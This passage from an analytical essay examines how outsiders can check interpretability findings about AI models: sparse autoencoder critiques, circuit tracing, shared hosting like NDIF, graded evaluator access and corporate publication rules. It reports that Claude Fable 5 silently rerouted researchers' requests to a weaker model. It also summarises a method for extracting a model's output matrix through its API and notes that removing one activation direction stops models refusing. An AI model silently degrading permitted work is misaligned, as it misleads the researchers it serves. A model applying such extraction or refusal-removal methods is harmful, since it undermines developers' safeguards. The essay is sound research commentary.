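A company could run all these tests on its own model, and companies do publish unflattering results. Templeton and colleagues reported that 65% of the features in their largest Claude SAE never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. OpenAI reported that running GPT-4's activations through its SAE lowered the model's performance to about that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The DeepMind team that turned away from SAEs was criticising its own work.

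Without access to model weights, outsiders could have done very little of this critical work. They could have run the test on artificial directions and objected, as Templeton and colleagues themselves do, that nobody knows the right answer for a real model. The random baselines and repeated training runs required activations, and therefore weights. Released SAEs would not have been enough, because a critic who wants to freeze the decoder or change the random initialization has to train new ones. Open models and free training code, such as the library that Korznikov and colleagues used, contributed more to this work than released SAEs did.

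Released SAEs also let researchers check how accurately the standard score measures the remaining error. Delisle and Tan examined several public collections and found that the score understated this error by a factor of about two in Gemma Scope 2, and hardly at all in the first Gemma Scope or in OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. For Qwen Scope, a collection for the Qwen models, the factor was nearly 100. Its developers had removed extreme activations before training but had not stated the cut-off. Because the model was open, Delisle and Tan could try three cut-offs, and each reduced the factor to about 1.03.

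Open SAEs also let people with few resources take part in this research. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025), a lone researcher at Mongol AI applied a statistical test from genomics and similar fields to a public SAE for the very small model Pythia-70M. The test limits the share of false discoveries across many candidates. Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed as related to the sentiment of film reviews. The paper goes too far in treating the rest as noise, since a feature for legal jargon should fail a test about film reviews. Because the SAE is public, anyone can test the same features on other topics.

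In Delisle and Tan's experiments, SAEs trained with an ordinary sparsity penalty mostly avoided the problem, and 95–100% of their top features recurred in every model tested. Templeton and colleagues used that kind of penalty on Claude 3 Sonnet, so the features they found may be more stable than the TopK results suggest. This guess rests on open results, but no one outside Anthropic can check it.

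### Circuit tracing

SAEs describe a model's activations at one point in the network. OpenAI noted as a limitation that they don't explain how the model computes a feature or what later parts of the network do with it. Anthropic's circuit tracing is meant to explain both. In March 2025 the company published studies that applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, the model appeared to work out "Texas" internally before arriving at "Austin".

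The method uses transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. An SAE rebuilds the activation it receives, while a transcoder takes what goes into one block of the network and predicts what comes out, again using only a few active features. Researchers put transcoders in place of the original blocks and run a prompt. For every pair of connected features, they then calculate

contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the link

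If a "Texas" feature has strength 3 and its link to an "Austin" feature has weight 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the "Austin" feature's input. Researchers draw the largest contributions as arrows to make an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the answer. Transcoders make errors, so part of the computation is missing from the graph. To test an arrow, a researcher can switch off the "Texas" feature in the real model and see whether "Austin" becomes less likely.

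On 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free code library for making such graphs on open-weight models. Visitors to Neuronpedia can also make and share them in a browser without writing code. The release included worked examples on two small models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, and graphs that nobody had analysed yet, for others to study. Two participants in an Anthropic fellowship, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the library, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia.

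The Gemma graphs depend on transcoders that Google DeepMind trained for Gemma Scope. Anthropic could offer a working tool quickly because a competitor had already released the model and the most expensive component. Anthropic's team used the tools to study multi-step reasoning and how the small models handle different languages. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research published a joint account of their attempts to replicate and extend the method on open models.

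This is probably the best case so far of a company helping others build on its interpretability work, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to check the original results. An outsider can find and test a "Texas" step in Gemma, but only Anthropic has the transcoders and weights needed to do the same in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders also can't tell how typical the published examples are. Anthropic said its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and only the company has seen the rest.

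### Whether small open models mislead

Everything outsiders have learned about SAEs comes from models smaller and weaker than the best closed ones of their time. A company could fairly object that faults in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B are weak evidence of faults in one for Claude. Some evidence supports this objection. Templeton and colleagues suspect that large models spread features over several layers, which would make an SAE at any single layer less adequate as models grow. They also think they missed most of Claude's features, and that finding all of them could take more computing power than training the model did. A test on a small model would not reveal either difficulty. Nanda's failure to find some J-space effects in Qwen may also support the objection.

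There is evidence on the other side as well. Anthropic's own research went from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet with essentially the same loss, and the loss fell predictably as the researchers spent more computing power. The method's early critics had worried that it would not scale, and on that point the toy model turned out to be a good guide. Delisle and Tan's results allow a more direct comparison because they applied one procedure to models of very different sizes:

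| Model | Parameters | Share of the top 50 features that recur |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.12 billion | 6% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.16 billion | 9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 10% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7 billion | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 56% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 38% |

Model size explains almost none of this variation. The three Pythia models range from 0.16 to 6.9 billion parameters and get nearly the same result, while Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B are similar in size and get very different results. The results vary with the model family, and most of all with how much of the variance lies along the single dominant direction. They also vary by layer within a model. In Pythia-1.4B, 8% of the top features recurred at a middle layer and 96% at the last layer.

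The objection is therefore right that results may not carry over to Claude, but size matters less than it implies. A study of one small model can mislead just as badly about another small model. Testing only Gemma would have suggested that important features nearly always recur, while testing only GPT-2 would have suggested the opposite. The remedy is to test many models, which open weights allow, because testing a single model, even a much larger one, would not have revealed the pattern.

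A company that thinks its own model is different can also test whether it is. Delisle and Tan's procedure is public and took only a few training runs per model. Anthropic could repeat it on Claude 3 Sonnet, which it retired in 2025, and publish a single percentage without releasing any weights.

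## Access to models without releasing them

Delisle and Tan, as outsiders, would depend on Anthropic's goodwill to have their test run on Claude. Several researchers have proposed a service that would let outsiders experiment on a model hosted on someone else's computers. This could help because developers of the most capable models keep the weights closed, and the strongest open-weight models are too large for most university laboratories to run.

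### Open models that few laboratories can run

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap is six months if the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher than the closed model's. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the average lag at three months.

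The gap between open and closed models is probably larger than public benchmarks suggest. Epoch AI's researchers note that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public ones, and that developers of closed models sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, by a group that includes the creators of the WeirdML benchmark, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The group's private tests may overstate the gap a little, because some companies that host open models run them badly. In computer security, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

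Even so, a few months' lag matters less for interpretability than one might expect, because companies often publish findings about models that are no longer their newest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the subject of the emotion paper, scores 147.2 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in January 2026, scores 148.2, a difference well within the margin of error. So when Anthropic published the paper in April, anyone could download a model about as capable as the one it described. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, while the outsiders who tested the emotion vectors used models with at most 31 billion.

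They had good reason to choose small models. To run a model, a laboratory must hold all its weights in the memory of its graphics processors:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, by far the most of any open-weight model when the company announced it in July 2026. At one byte each, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a laboratory would need 20 of them just to hold the weights, not counting activations. Compressed to half a byte each, the weights would still take up 1,400 gigabytes, more than a standard server with eight H200s can hold.

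Few academics have anything like that. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions about their computing resources. Only about a tenth had access to the H100, then Nvidia's leading chip. They found that four graphics processors could retrain Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, in 18 days, but Kimi K3 is 2,800 times that size. A group can rent a large server for an afternoon, which might be enough for a one-off test such as computing a lens. But interpretability researchers often spend months trying things that fail, and few university budgets can cover renting one for that long.

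### Shevlane's proposal

Until 2022, most debate about responsible publication in AI concerned which information to release (the paper, the code or the weights). Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that this was too narrow because a model is also a tool, and developers can let people use it without giving them the code or weights. Under structured access, the developer controls what users do with the model and prevents them from removing those controls by modifying or copying it. Both are easiest when the model runs on the developer's servers. OpenAI's GPT-3 service was an early example.

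Shevlane used DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, to show why withholding selected information works badly. Microsoft's researchers worried about offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate anything unless they found a substitute for that code online, and then they could use the model without restriction. An operator that runs a model as a service can allow some uses and block others, and can change the rules later.

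For interpretability, the most useful part of the proposal lets an outsider upload an analysis tool, which the developer runs on the private model before sending back the results. The critic who suspects that the faulty-code direction really measures program length would no longer have to test the idea on N. The critic could send the developer the length-matched pairs and a script that recomputes *v* and repeats the intervention on M. The developer would return only the number of times M then reports a bug. Without seeing any activations, the critic would learn whether the effect survives, and this would count as a reproduction.

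The arrangement suits a critic who already knows what to test, but it works less well for exploration, where a researcher wants to see the activations and quickly try another idea. The critic also has to trust the company to run the script faithfully on the right version of M, which is awkward when the purpose is to check the company's work. As an alternative, Shevlane suggested giving approved researchers deeper access if they agreed not to share details that would help someone rebuild the model.

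Many smaller developers could not afford to build such a service. Shevlane proposed a central hub to host models from many organisations, where experts would apply common standards to decide who could use each model and for what.

One objection to structured access is that it gives developers power over their own critics. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, including a minimum level of access for outsiders running interpretability tests. Shevlane's second reply was that releasing a model lets people use it but gives them no say over how others use it, and that those who already have power may gain the most. Workers, for example, cannot choose to use surveillance software on their bosses. This second reply concerns the use of AI in society and does little for scientific checking, because critics want to run experiments without the company's permission.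 The first reply is better, but it works only if a government or independent body sets the rules.

### What researchers wanted in 2023

Bucknall and Trager studied how much access to models researchers need. They surveyed published papers and interviewed AI researchers about how they used models, how limited access had affected their work, and what they expected to need. Bucknall and Trager sorted access into sampling from a model, fine-tuning it (training it further), inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having background information such as the training data.

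The access researchers needed varied a lot with the kind of work. Researchers who tested a model's capabilities mostly needed to send prompts and read answers, preferably after fine-tuning the model for the task. Those who wanted to explain why a model had an ability needed to know about its size and training, and often could not draw conclusions without that information. People who studied behaviour found only in the most capable systems sometimes dropped projects because they could not get a suitable model. Interpretability researchers needed the most access, since they had to read and change activations and weights.

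Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build research interfaces. Their list of improvements is also a fair guide to what ordinary interfaces lacked in 2023:

- clear information about which model is answering, and about its size and training
- the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, and control over how it picks one
- old versions that stay available after new ones appear
- fine-tuning, with a proper description of the procedure
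- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

Nothing on this list would let an outsider read a model's activations. Bucknall and Trager thought access to internals would become more important if interpretability produced reliable, standard tests, and the researchers they interviewed disagreed about how likely that was. Waiting for the methods to mature is reasonable if the purpose of access is to test a model's safety, but less so if the purpose is to evaluate the methods themselves, because outsiders need access to internals to help with that evaluation.

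### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a public project led by David Bau at Northeastern University in Boston, is the closest thing to Shevlane's hub. It keeps large open-weight models running on shared computers and lets researchers elsewhere experiment on the models' internals. The US National Science Foundation gave it a $9 million grant in 2024. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built it, describe the system in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024). They also surveyed the literature and found a growing gap between the models that researchers examined internally and the largest ones available.

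Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free code library. To test the faulty-code direction on an open model, N, a researcher would proceed roughly as follows:

1. On a laptop, the researcher writes a few lines of code that name a layer of N, add *αv* to its activations, and mark the final answer as something to keep.
2. NNsight does not run these lines at once. It records them as a graph, a list of operations and the order in which they depend on one another.
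3. The library sends the graph to NDIF, where N is already in memory.
4. The server runs N on the prompt, pauses at the chosen layer to carry out the researcher's operations, and continues with the changed activations.
5. It returns only the values that the researcher marked.

Because the researcher's instructions are separate from the model, many people can share one copy without affecting one another's results. Nobody has to load the model for each experiment, which is slow and expensive when the model is very large. The same code runs on the researcher's own machine if the model fits there, so a student can debug an experiment on a small model and then send it to a large one.

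In its pilot phase, NDIF hosted Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open model. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take up 810 gigabytes, far more than most of the researchers in Khandelwal's survey could have run. NDIF's users are mainly people who know what experiment they want to do but lack the hardware.

NDIF serves only open-weight models, so it lets researchers study models too large to run themselves, but not models whose weights are unreleased. A researcher can use it to test whether a finding about Claude holds in a large open-weight model, but not to reproduce the finding on Claude itself. Such tests would help answer the complaint that outsiders test only small models.

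No developer seems to offer a comparable service for a leading closed model. Anthropic has offered more limited access. In May 2024 it let the public talk for a day to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, and soon afterwards invited applications to try an experimental interface for adjusting a selection of features. Users of the demonstration could see that one intervention worked, but Anthropic had chosen the feature and the strength, whereas NDIF users can choose any layer and any direction, including ones the model's developer never considered.

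A company could provide the missing service with existing technology. NDIF already lets many outside users intervene on one shared model, and the company could run similar software on its own servers, with stricter rules about what data it returns.

### Graded access for evaluators

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, who stressed the need for continued access to old models, also proposed a common three-level scale for the access that companies give to external evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. These evaluators often get limited access, little background information and not much time, so they may miss a danger. The proposal treats access to the model, information about it and the time allowed as separate matters, since a week with full access may be less useful than two months with partial access.

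| Level | Access to the model | Information | What it would allow for the faulty-code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Counting how often M detects a bug |
| AL2 | Grey-box, a partial view of the inside | Substantial | Perhaps checking that *h·v* separates faulty programs from correct ones, if the view includes activations |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Changing *h* and testing whether *v* affects the answer |

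The scale is meant to clarify what "appropriate access" means in the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the code, published in July 2025, to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code calls for independent outside evaluation in many cases and for "appropriate access", which it does not define. Charnock and colleagues believe their levels match the code's different standards of access, though they expect those standards to change.

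With a shared scale, readers would notice that a company was offering only AL1 access if it described a week of chatting with its model as an external evaluation. The levels describe access but do not oblige anyone to give it. They are also meant for evaluators whom a company has accepted, usually under a contract that may limit what they publish. An AL3 evaluator could settle whether the "desperate" vector drives blackmail in Claude, but a doctoral student with a good objection to the emotion paper would not normally count as an evaluator.

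Even black-box research can require permission. The Federation of American Scientists complained that companies' terms forbid outsiders from testing whether models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can be jailbroken (tricked into ignoring their safeguards) in ways that threaten national security. It wants legal protection for researchers who run these tests in good faith.

### Theft, misuse and cost

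Developers have sound reasons to limit access, and theft is the easiest to demonstrate. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted part of several closed models through the ordinary paid interface. Their target was *W*, the matrix that turns a model's final list of activations, *g*, into its scores for the next token, *z*:

*z* = *W g*

If *g* has *d* entries, then *W* has *d* columns, and every *z* is a weighted sum of those columns. If *d* is 2,048, at most 2,048 lists of scores can be independent of one another, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The attacker collects scores for several thousand prompts and finds *d* by counting how many of the lists are independent. A further calculation recovers *W*, apart from an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The researchers extracted this matrix from two small OpenAI models for less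 than $20, and they estimated that extracting the one in GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

The attack used token scores, which were among the things Bucknall and Trager wanted research interfaces to provide. Activations from the middle of a model would reveal more, including the width of each layer, which a researcher can find by counting the entries. But *W* is only one of hundreds of matrices, and nobody has shown that a few thousand activations are enough to rebuild a large model. Limiting the number of queries also makes any such attack slower and easier to notice. Returning only summaries, such as the number of changed answers, would leak far less.

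Misuse is harder to prevent, because the same operation may serve as an experiment or an attack. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that removing one direction from the activations of 13 open chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests. Anyone who could freely add and remove directions in Claude could presumably look for a similar one. A company could let outsiders intervene but screen what the model writes, or let them measure activations freely but allow only people it has vetted to intervene.

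Full release remains riskier than either. AISI calls the misuse risk from releasing a dangerous model's weights "persistent and irreversible", and values the lag between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to prepare. This argument supports keeping new weights closed, but it barely applies to supervised experiments on a company's servers, where the company can end access at any moment.

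The case for restricting access is weaker still for older models. If open-weight models had matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on general ability by early 2026, someone who wanted to misuse a model that capable could already download one and remove its safeguards. Allowing researchers to intervene on Sonnet 4.5 would add little to that danger, except perhaps in areas such as computer security, where open models lag by more. Access could still reveal trade secrets, since Anthropic's newer models may share parts of the design. Companies could start by giving access to models about a year old, which are often the ones studied in published papers.

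Secure hardware can partly address both theft and distrust. A processor can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called an enclave, and produce a signed record of which program and model it ran. The outsider would not see the weights, and the company could not secretly substitute another model or script. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI, using GPT-2 in place of a confidential model. The trial shows that the idea works on a small scale, but someone still has to judge whether the results that leave the enclave are harmless and decide how much detail to release.

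For large companies, cost is the least convincing of the three reasons. They would need staff to vet applicants, maintain old models and adapt software designed to serve customers quickly, but the experiments can be cheap. Nanda's team computed a lens for a 397-billion-parameter model in an hour. Small developers may be unable to afford the expense, which is why Shevlane proposed a shared hub.

### Claude Fable 5 goes offline

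Whoever runs a service can also change it or switch it off. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of its programming model Codex three days' notice that it would withdraw the model, although many published papers depended on it. Kapoor and Narayanan objected in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that this would stop other researchers from checking those papers. OpenAI then kept Codex available to researchers who applied.

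When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, researchers had two surprises of this kind within days. First, they noticed that for some work on building AI models, Fable passed their requests to a weaker model without telling them. According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, the company apologised and made the limits visible. Fortune (2026) reported protests from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who had led work on open models at the research institute AI2, called the hidden limits "appalling".

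Hidden rerouting is a particular problem for anyone who studies the model. An outsider who measured how well Fable did such work might have unknowingly measured a different model and published a wrong number. Three years earlier, Bucknall and Trager had asked for clarity about which model is answering. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, argued that the company should have set up a programme to give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards. A reader who works on language models for genomics replied that they would not try to use Fable because its filters raised too many false alarms.

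On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable a greeting every minute, which logged the last reply at 9:57 that evening and an error message a minute later (Willison, 2026). Users therefore had less than five hours between the order and the cut-off, and most had no warning.

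Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Outsiders could not test Anthropic's account on Fable itself because the order had removed the model.

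Security researchers were among the first to object, since they use such models to find flaws before attackers do. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that dozens of prominent security leaders warned that the order could weaken American defences. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, said it set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Woodward told Scientific American that he expected the suspension to discourage people from relying on US companies and feared that Chinese companies would capture the market.

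Access came back unevenly. Around 1 July, more than 100 American institutions had Mythos again while the public still had no Fable, according to *The Once And Future Fable #5* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Ordinary subscribers got Fable back later that month. An interruption of a few weeks can ruin an experiment that compares a model's behaviour over time, though it is tolerable for someone who uses the model to write code. A researcher at a foreign university also could not have known in June whether the model would ever return.

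The suspension affected only ordinary access, but a company that let outsiders study activations on its servers would be subject to the same orders. NDIF could also close if its funding ran out. But its users, unlike Fable's, could finish their experiments on the same models if they found a machine with enough memory, because the models' weights are public and NNsight would run on that machine.

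## Papers held back for competition or for safety

Critics of the emotion vectors and the J-space could read the published work. When a company keeps a finding to itself, outsiders can't test it and usually don't know it exists. Companies hold papers back to protect their products, and sometimes because they believe others could use a result to cause harm. Google DeepMind is the best-documented case of commercial withholding. Withholding for safety has a longer record, which includes two influenza papers that an American advisory board first wanted to redact and later agreed to release.

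### Google's publication rules

In 2017 eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the network design behind almost every current language model. OpenAI built ChatGPT on it, and when the chatbot became popular at the end of 2022, Google was behind a competitor that had used its research. Google responded in early 2023 by letting its researchers publish AI papers only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which cites the Washington Post.

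That April Google merged DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, with its other main AI group. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the merged laboratory had made publishing harder still. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" now had to wait six months. Researchers also needed several approvals before publishing anything, according to Investing.com's summary, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," one current researcher said, as quoted in Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

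Three former DeepMind scientists also said the company was reluctant to release studies that showed Google's Gemini doing worse than its rivals. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says the reported reason was that DeepMind did not want to seem "hostile".

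A six-month embargo delays what readers learn, whereas selecting papers by their results can mislead readers permanently. Suppose DeepMind's researchers compare Gemini with a rival on 20 tasks and Gemini wins 10. If the company publishes all 10 wins and only two of the losses, readers will see Gemini win 10 of 12 comparisons, or 83%. Outsiders who repeated the published comparisons wouldn't discover the selection, because each paper would be accurate.

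DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that it did not block papers about security flaws, but published them after giving the affected developer time to fix the problem. Since DeepMind defended the new rules, there is little reason to doubt that they exist. The claim about unflattering results is less well supported, because it comes from a few anonymous people, some of whom had left unhappy, and nobody has publicly identified a paper that the company suppressed.

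There seem to be no later reports that DeepMind has relaxed the rules. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described companies in general as withholding research they might once have shared. In August, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported an analysis by the data company Zeki showing that DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had fallen from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made the laboratory less attractive, and one scientist had told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer".

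The rules may have contributed to the departures, but there is little evidence that they did. Staff who spoke to Nolan also mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which publishes much about how it builds its best models. People who cared mainly about publishing would have had little reason to move to either company.

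### Interpretability at DeepMind

DeepMind's interpretability team posted disappointing results on sparse autoencoders less than a week before the Financial Times article, and it kept publishing after April 2025. It released Gemma Scope 2 later that year, and in July 2026 Neel Nanda, who leads the team, published his test of Anthropic's J-space, including the parts that failed. DeepMind's reviewers were therefore not blocking all interpretability research, or even all negative results about it.

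However, those studies used open-weight models, and the bad news was about a research method, not Gemini. A harder test for DeepMind would be a paper like Anthropic's on blackmail, but reporting something alarming in DeepMind's own flagship product. Outsiders cannot tell whether DeepMind has ever refused to publish such a paper, or whether anyone there has written one. Nanda plans to build a lens for auditing Gemini, which may eventually provide a test case.

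As a side effect, the rules could encourage DeepMind researchers who want to avoid a long review to study Gemma. Outsiders can reproduce studies of Gemma, so the public would get more findings it can check, but fewer about the model Google's customers use.

In early 2024, Anthropic said it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, for competitive reasons (Albergotti, 2024, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*). Under that policy, an interpretability paper should be published as safety research. But a detailed account of how Claude works could also help a competitor build a better model, and Anthropic decides whether a paper counts as safety or capabilities research.

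### A falling transparency score

Nobody outside the companies can count the papers they hold back. The nearest thing to a measured trend is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton score AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, how the models work and how people use them. The researchers ask each company for a report and, if it declines, collect what information they can find.

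| Edition | Companies scored | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The 2025 mean comes from the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), while Stanford University (2025) gives it as 40. Much of the drop from 58 comes from changes in which companies were scored and how, rather than from companies becoming more secretive. The 2025 edition added four companies with very low scores: DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. The other nine average about 50. The researchers also replaced some indicators and made others stricter, so a company that disclosed the same information as the year before could lose points.

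Comparisons between companies are safer, because all of them were scored on the same new indicators. IBM and Writer raised their scores considerably under the stricter test, while OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and fifth and sixth in 2025. Anthropic rose from fifth to second, although it did not write a report for the latest edition. Only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

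Six developers, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Hollowell lacked this kind of information when rebuilding the emotion vectors, because Anthropic's paper did not state how many layers Claude has. Releasing a model's weights discloses it, and the five developers that do so outscored the other eight overall, though Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta still finished in the bottom half. Outsiders can examine every activation in Alibaba's Qwen, for example, but still know little about its training data.

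### Whether to publish mechanistic interpretability

When a company withholds the size of its model, the obvious reason is competition. Some safety researchers have asked whether they should withhold interpretability papers to avoid helping such companies. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, collected the arguments and asked several colleagues for their opinions.

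Hobbhahn and Chan worried that people who understand a system better can usually improve it. An interpretability study might directly reveal a way to make models more capable, though they knew of no case. It might instead give someone else an idea for an improvement. They found two papers on better architectures whose authors confirmed that they were inspired by Anthropic's work on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came next. Interpretability tools might also speed up ordinary engineering by showing developers sooner whether a model has learned what they wanted.

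Two papers are not many, and Hobbhahn and Chan noted that most progress in AI had come from broad ideas plus trial and error, but they did not find this very reassuring. If interpretability had done little for capabilities because it did not yet work well, the danger would grow as the methods improved. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers they asked, thought that aligning a model would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Anyone who could do that could probably also build much stronger systems. One commenter compared the problem to quantum mechanics, which can't be separated into knowledge useful only for reactors and knowledge useful only for bombs.

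Stephen Casper disagreed about the facts, pointing out that most techniques for making models more interpretable had made them perform worse. He also saw no reason to single out interpretability when other safety research had done far more to improve commercial chatbots. Nanda thought that choosing what to research mattered more than choosing whether to publish it, because work too harmful to publish is mostly not worth doing. He opposed secrecy in a field where so much was still unknown.

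One argument for publishing is that researchers take more care over work they expect strangers to read, and those strangers find mistakes. Publishing also lets newcomers build on work they would never see if it were shared only among friends. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne added that publishing helps with recruitment. His colleagues were going to publish something anyway, and he would rather it were interpretability research than another way to make models stronger.

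Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a large community whose members would share results only with each other and promise not to use them to build stronger systems. Hobbhahn and Chan proposed a milder policy, under which researchers would first show their riskiest findings to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely. They thought the riskiest findings were basic insights into how networks work, and that further examples of a known mechanism were nearly harmless.

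The history of sparse autoencoders since then supports open publication. Much of the useful criticism came from people no one would have thought to include on a list of trusted readers, such as a lone researcher at a Mongolian company. Members of a trusted circle also tend to share assumptions, a complaint critics already make about the safety field. However, nobody seems to have measured whether interpretability has sped up capabilities since 2023. Hobbhahn and Chan also argued that a few findings would do most of the good and most of the harm. If so, several harmless papers are only weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

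One of the lesser worries about publishing safety research justifies a narrower kind of secrecy, in which researchers publish a method but keep some of its test cases private. If they publish a tool that detects deception along with all the cases they use to test it, developers may train their models until the models pass. The models could then learn to deceive in ways the tool misses. Keeping some test cases private would guard against this.

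### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had already tried holding back an AI model for safety. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a piece of text more convincingly than earlier models. The company published the paper but released only the smallest version of the model, with about a twelfth as many parameters, because it feared that people would use the full version to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released two larger versions over the following months and the full one in November. The delay was supposed to give people time to study the risks and prepare.

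In a survey run with researchers at Cornell University, readers gave text from the full GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. Text from the next smaller version scored 6.72, so by August 2019 the public had a model almost as credible as the one OpenAI was still withholding. OpenAI also trained a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but warned that this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

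OpenAI's delay depended on others also holding back their versions of the model. An undergraduate in Munich trained his own version that summer and decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI, among others. In August, six months into OpenAI's nine-month delay, two master's students at Brown University released a copy of the full model, which they said had taken about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

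The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The latter seems more likely, because the flood of fake news that OpenAI had feared did not arrive after the model became freely available. The delayed release still set a precedent for caution with later models. Some researchers at the time accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

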